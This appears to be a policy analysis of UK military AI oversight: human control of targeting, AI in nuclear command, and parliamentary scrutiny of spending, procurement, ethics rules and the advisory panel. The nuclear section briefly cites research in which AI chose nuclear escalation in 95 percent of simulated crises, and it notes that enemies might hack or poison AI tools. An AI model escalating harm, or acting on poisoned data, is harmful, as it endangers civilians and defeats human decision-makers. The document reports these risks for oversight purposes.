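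The ministry's published guidance for suppliers supports the milder reading, though with some ambiguity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) includes the principle "Assume automation; prove trust" and a request for software that identifies targets and presents them to users automatically. In one scenario, AI ranks the targets and sends drones to keep watching them, while human operators check its output against the rules of engagement. The accompanying requirements keep humans in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this gives the decisions to the machine. The intended meaning is presumably that the AI should help and the humans decide, but the wording is unfortunate in a requirement about human control. In another of the ministry's examples, which POST reproduced, enemy drones get past a warship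 and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat.

Slogans and planning papers are good evidence of what designers are aiming at and what suppliers will think the ministry wants, but not of how a unit will fight, which also depends on its orders and rules of engagement. To judge human control, Parliament would need to know what operators see, how often they reject a target, what happens if they do not answer, and how many targets they handle. If the system proposed 300 targets an hour to three operators, each would have at most 36 seconds per target.

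American experience suggests this is a practical worry. After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at the command responsible had relied too much on the AI in Maven, Palantir's targeting system, according to Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). A similar check may still be worth having in Britain's system, provided operators do not come to rely too much on it.

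### AI in nuclear command

The committee wanted to keep AI out of both the final decision to use nuclear weapons and the systems that support it. Recommendation 19 asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders, and carry and authenticate their orders.

Lisvane conceded that this would mean giving up some benefits of machine learning, which could improve the detection of missiles, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and protect the systems from cyberattack. But he thought AI could also encourage arms races, leave less time for decisions, and make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. An enemy might hack an AI tool or poison its training data, and people might mistake its statistical correlations for facts.

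The ministry replied that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" Britain would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The government thus promised that people would make the decisions, whereas the committee had asked it to prohibit the technology. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports 40 incoming missiles, and the prime minister considers the report and decides what to do. The committee's prohibition would have ruled out this system, even though using it this way is consistent with the government's promise.

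The prime minister has to judge how far to believe the alarm. In an invented example, the system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm that day would be false about 99 times in 100. In a severe crisis, with the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about nine times in ten. A leader who is told only that the system is "99.99 percent accurate" could therefore make a catastrophic mistake even with full control over the decision.

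Christopher King, who headed the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN's disarmament office, made a similar point to the committee in June 2023. He said that even where people control the use of nuclear weapons, they need accurate information and as much time as possible. James Johnson, who teaches strategy at Aberdeen, told the same session that an American president would have about 30 minutes to respond to Russian land-based missiles and perhaps 15 to respond to missiles from a submarine. Britain is under less pressure to fire first, because its missiles are on a submarine at sea that should survive an attack. This makes a false alarm less dangerous for Britain than for a country with missiles in silos, and weakens any argument that Britain needs AI for speed.

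Past false alarms do not show whether software would help. Lord Stevens cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The Earl of Erroll, recalling a false alarm on the American side, thought that AI might have spotted the error sooner, or might have done the opposite. Computer Weekly has since reported research in which AI chose nuclear escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. That is a strong reason not to ask such a model how to respond to an attack, but it is less relevant to software that only has to distinguish a missile from sunlight on a cloud.

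The committee's wording did not make this distinction, although its chair sometimes did. Lisvane told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence might feed into political and military decisions, but that the committee was concerned about handing the decisions themselves to AI. A bill then before the US Congress was also narrower than recommendation 19. Johnson described it as denying federal money to automated systems that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The ministry could probably have supported a similar international rule without changing its policy. A stricter rule might also have required a separate, AI-free sensor to confirm any warning before it reached the prime minister.

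Johnson doubted that states would keep AI out altogether. Russia and China appeared to be integrating it rapidly, and he saw some merit in the argument that an American ban would remove their incentive to negotiate. Verification would also be difficult, because inspectors can measure and monitor nuclear material much more easily than software. King accepted that a treaty might be impossible to verify or enforce, but thought that even a political commitment by all the nuclear states would reduce the risk. He suggested seeking one at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though he was not very optimistic.

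In April 2024, Minto called on the other nuclear states to match Britain's promise to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons. King wanted an agreement that also prohibited interference with other countries' nuclear command systems, because an attacker could use AI to fake a warning or break into the controls. Neither Britain's promise nor a ban on AI in its own systems would prevent such attacks.

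## Accountability to Parliament and the public

The Ministry of Defence's assurances about human control are mostly about procedures that outsiders never see. The committee argued that ministers needed "democratic endorsement" for autonomous weapons. According to *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, UK Parliament's press notice issued with the report, that endorsement included better public understanding of the weapons, a larger role for Parliament in decisions about them, and continued public confidence in their development and use.

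The recommendations are more modest than the phrase suggests. None of the 36 would give Parliament a vote before the armed forces adopt a weapon, and a minister could try to raise public confidence through advertising alone. The committee asked for time, information, a more open ministry, and officials able to check what companies sell them.

| Subject | What the committee wanted | What the ministry answered |
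|---|---|---|
| Parliament (recommendation 34) | Enough time and information for Parliament and its select committees to examine AI policy, and no use of secrecy to avoid accountability | It called accountability to Parliament "of paramount importance" and promised to share suitable information on classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms" |
| The public (35) | Engagement with the public on autonomous weapons, and ethics at the heart of policy | It said defence did not usually consult or poll the public, and cited its contacts with experts and civil society |
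| Spending (1 and 2) | Annual figures for AI in the ministry's regular financial statistics | It supported transparency but said AI costs were hard to separate out. It was exploring "medium-term solutions" |
| Ethics Advisory Panel (32 and 33) | Publication of its terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, a yearly transparency report, and a remit covering armed conflict and autonomous weapons | It would publish the minutes, terms and membership, and consider regular reporting. It thought the remit already covered both subjects |
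| Procurement (28 and 29) | An overhaul led by independent executives, with clear criteria for each system and regular independent audits | It agreed that much had to change, and would examine options for outside expertise |
| Staff (30 and 31) | Enough qualified people to examine suppliers' offers, through new pay scales or secondments | It would explore flexible allowances and more exchanges with industry |

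### Time and information for Parliament

The Ministry of Defence cited its co-operation with the inquiry, including closed briefings for members, as evidence of its openness. But the committee had disbanded by then, and the ministry did not say which parliamentarians would get such briefings in future, how often, or who would decide that a subject was too secret for a briefing. According to Hansard, Lord Lisvane told the Lords that the government had accepted the recommendation without showing how accountability would be achieved.

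The Earl of Erroll thought parliamentary scrutiny "will be too slow", although he agreed that some was necessary. His concern is reasonable for individual products. Lord Mitchell said the committee had not noticed Anduril, a Californian company whose AI weapons were in use in Ukraine by the time of the debate. But a large targeting system takes years to build, and the rules on who may approve it need not change every month, so Parliament can examine both at its normal pace.

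Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, asked the minister to ensure that "undue caution" did not hold back progress. He thought the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulated lethal force remarkably well. Parliament can only judge whether this holds for a new weapon if the ministry shows it how the regulation works. Houghton also said the subject would need "persistent and dynamic stewardship", which a committee appointed for a single year cannot provide.

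Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, compared autonomous weapons to in vitro fertilisation. He credited Baroness Warnock's commission with engaging the public and turning something that sounded like science fiction into an ordinary part of life. The comparison has limits, because the ministry cannot publish details that would help an enemy evade a weapon, but people do not need secret information to consider whether a machine should ever choose a human target. The ministry's examples of public engagement were a summit during a technology week and a government survey of attitudes to data and AI in general, neither of which was likely to show what the public thinks about weapons.

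### What the ministry spends

The ministry compared counting AI spending to working out the value of the AI in a smartphone. Lord Stevens agreed, and rejected the committee's recommendation because AI would become "ubiquitous, embedded and financially impossible to demarcate". He also wanted Parliament to let officials experiment without trying to catch them out afterwards.

The Earl of Minto nevertheless gave the House several figures in April 2024, each of which measures something different:

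- **The total of about 250 projects** covers work of any size and purpose, and gives no indication of cost.
- **More than £54 million** went on AI-specific research in the last financial year, after spending on it had tripled in three years.
- **£115 million** was the direct total over those three years.
- **About £400 million** was his rough estimate for activities outside pure research. He did not say what period it covered.

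Lord St John of Bletso had said he could find no figure for the share of the defence budget going to AI weapons, and Minto's numbers do not include one. If the £400 million was for one year, the ministry was spending over seven times as much on using AI as on researching it, but if it was for three years, the ratio was about three and a half.

Stevens was right that nobody could produce an exact total. The ministry could still publish a partial total every year, covering research and any contract mainly for AI. It had already said it would make AI a separate category in its purchasing, partly to support transparency about spending. The partial total would exclude AI inside larger systems, such as image recognition in a missile, and would exclude more as AI spread into ordinary equipment, but Parliament could use it to ask about the trend in spending.

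Later figures are much larger but no easier to interpret. The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 committed £1.8 billion to the Digital Targeting Web up to 2030, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). It also projected spending of £17 billion on the web and the ministry's wider "digital backbone" between 2030 and 2035. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put the plan's allocation for autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. These are budgets for whole programmes, which presumably include a good deal of ordinary hardware and networking, and none is the annual AI figure that the committee requested.

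### Buying AI and hiring people to check it

Staffing matters to accountability because Parliament depends on ministers for information, and ministers depend on officials. Suppose a company offers software that finds 95 percent of the tanks in test images. An official should ask how often it reports tanks that are not there, whether any images show snow, and whether the ministry can run its own tests. An official who does not know to ask these questions will pass the company's figure to the minister, who may repeat it to Parliament. The ministry pays about half of what commercial employers do, so it will struggle to hire people who know what to ask.

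The committee wanted the ministry to specify objectives before buying a system, keep checking them after deployment, and make suppliers support products throughout their life. The ministry's reply was mostly about speed. It had set up a unit called Commercial X to buy digital technology faster and work with smaller companies. The ministry did not directly answer the committee's specific request for independent auditing.

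Mitchell told the Lords that the ministry was comfortable buying hardware from companies such as BAE Systems, but not dealing with the "tech bros" of Silicon Valley. He doubted that it had heard the committee's suggestion of borrowing staff from industry. This was a little unfair, since the ministry had promised "greater talent interchange" and Lisvane had welcomed it. Borrowed staff would also have a conflict of interest if they had to assess their usual employer's products.

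There was still a shortage of staff in October 2025. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a Ministry of Defence report on how its organisations were managing AI, found that the most significant challenge they all identified was a lack of suitably qualified people. The organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry acknowledged that some of them might lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers". By then, a House of Commons report had also examined AI expertise in defence.

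In 2026 the government tried to buy AI faster by relaxing the rules. According to Drone Wars, it gave Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development) £100 million and "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Exemptions may be sensible for a small trial, when the paperwork would cost more than the trial. They would be harder to defend for software that later selects targets, because an early contract may determine whether the ministry can inspect the model and its training data.

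### Verdicts on the response

Lisvane gave the government's response "two cheers so far". He welcomed six commitments, including those on human control, operator licensing and the review of the ethics panel, but regretted that the government had refused to define autonomous weapons or back an international instrument. Overall, he thought the response showed constructive intent.

Mitchell called the government's response "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", and said that the government had taken little on board. He had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date, and complained that the government had "totally ignored" this. But none of the 36 recommendations included such a mechanism, so the government did not have to address it in its written response. Mitchell asked for one again in the debate, and Minto did not offer one then either.

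The two men differed partly over how much weight to give the ministry's promises. The ministry had agreed to explore, examine or review many things, and Lisvane gave it credit for that. Drone Wars UK raised a different objection in the title of its 2024 commentary, *Proceed in Harmony*, which implied that the committee and the ministry were too close for the exchange to change much. That is too harsh on the committee, given what the ministry refused, but it fits the recommendations on accountability, where the two sides agreed on nearly everything except how to achieve it.

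### The "Dependable AI in Defence" rules

The most substantial promise was a set of rules for putting the ministry's five ethical principles into practice. In August 2023, Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) described the work as moving at "a snail's pace", based on ethics panel minutes that the group had obtained under freedom of information law. The ministry told the Lords committee that it would publish the rules in early 2024. It had issued them internally by May, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The public version, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), followed in November.

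Under these rules, a team developing a drone that recommends targets must assess the ethical risks at the start, and again if the project changes materially, rating them by likelihood and impact. The Army, or another large defence organisation, can approve a project with minor or moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rules single out AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention. If a system in use behaves unacceptably, its operators must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it.

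Each large organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. Where AI replaces human decisions or older software, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. This partly provides the comparison between machines and people that the committee wanted.

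A weakness of the rating system is that the level of approval depends on the risk that remains once controls are in place and "working as intended". A team might reasonably rate the drone's risk as severe if it attacked alone, but only moderate because a person has to approve each target. If that person is tired and approves everything, the control is not working as intended, but the project has already avoided the most senior approvers. For weapons, it would be safer to base the level of approval on the risk before controls.

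The rules are also less firm than they look. The ministry called them an "aiming point or ideal end state", and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. It declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thought compliance depended on how a system worked rather than what it did. It promised to review the rules at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

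The ministry said that its risk reviews would provide assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". Parliament gets that assurance only if ministers pass on what they learn. The October 2025 report was a useful start. Seventeen organisations, including the Royal Navy and a government pipeline agency, had appointed senior officers, and the ministry admitted that its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". But the ministry did not publish the organisations' statements, or say how many projects were in each risk category or whether anyone had halted a project. The report ended with a promise to implement "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them. Publishing the number of severe-risk projects, and how many of them ministers had approved, would give Parliament a good deal of useful information while revealing very little to an enemy.

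### The Ethics Advisory Panel

The ministry kept its promise to be more open about the Ethics Advisory Panel. By April 2024 it had published the panel's membership, its terms of reference and the minutes of its first six meetings. The Ministry of Defence (2024) listed an engineer from BAE Systems and a professor of applied ethics among the members. Two critics of British policy also attended later: Mariarosaria Taddeo, who had urged the committee to seek a realistic definition, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36.

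The panel has no power to make decisions. Minto called it independent, although its chair was the second permanent secretary, who also approves severe-risk projects and receives the yearly statements. This gave the members direct access to someone who could act on their advice, but they would be criticising his own decision if they objected to a project he had approved.

The wider remit required no concession from the ministry, which held that the panel could already discuss weapons and armed conflict. The important question was whether it did so in practice. In September 2023 the members had considered how three research projects applied the ethical principles. The ministry said it was examining whether independent experts could also look at sensitive cases.

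According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met on 3 December 2025 for the first time since February, although the ministry's website said it met several times a year. The chief scientific adviser was standing in as chair, and the ministry had not confirmed who would take over. The members spent an hour and a half discussing a revision of the ministry's AI policy and software that helps commanders choose targets. They wanted people to have established ways of disagreeing with a machine. They also warned that AI used before a targeting decision, such as to sort intelligence, could have an "invisible" influence on it, and suggested recording each use and how people had checked it.

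This was good advice for a ministry building the Digital Targeting Web. But the minutes record no examination of any particular British weapon. The members asked to meet more often, and the ministry promised them a schedule.

That meeting may have been the panel's last. Drone Wars reported in 2026 that the Ministry of Defence had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and remarked that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. In August 2026 the ministry still described the old panel on its website as a "key component" of its commitment to responsible AI and did not mention a successor. The new group's name matters less than whether it includes critics, publishes its minutes and sees real systems.

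### Oversight under the Burnham government

In the summer of 2026 the ministers answerable for military AI changed repeatedly. According to Drone Wars UK, John Healey resigned as defence secretary, Dan Jarvis succeeded him, Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In August the new government became the first foreign partner of Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let Britain train military AI on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

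Cole and Wilkinson urged the government to adopt mandatory testing and be more transparent about how it uses AI. They warned that rapid investment might otherwise undermine the security it was meant to provide. The ministry's 2024 rules already oblige teams to show that AI meets its performance targets, but these rules are an internal directive that the ministry can rewrite whenever it likes, and they require openness only within the limits of security. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, raised similar concerns about secrecy and weak safeguards, and about reliance on private contractors.

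Members of Parliament can still question ministers, but a written question is a weak tool. In October 2026 Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In the reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the minister mentioned a UN resolution, international summits and NATO, but not the negotiations on autonomous weapons, although the General Assembly's First Committee was to vote on them nine days later. Anderson could table another question, but he could not immediately press the minister on the omission, as a select committee can with a witness.

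Outsiders have supplied some of the missing information. Minto had counted about 250 AI projects without listing them. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* contains what the group believes is the first published list of British military AI programmes. The ministry refused to give the group or the national press any details of three Royal Air Force programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. There may be good reasons to conceal how they work, but it is harder to justify concealing even their general purpose. If that purpose is secret, the ministry could brief the Commons Defence Committee in private and give it the yearly statements that the second permanent secretary already receives.
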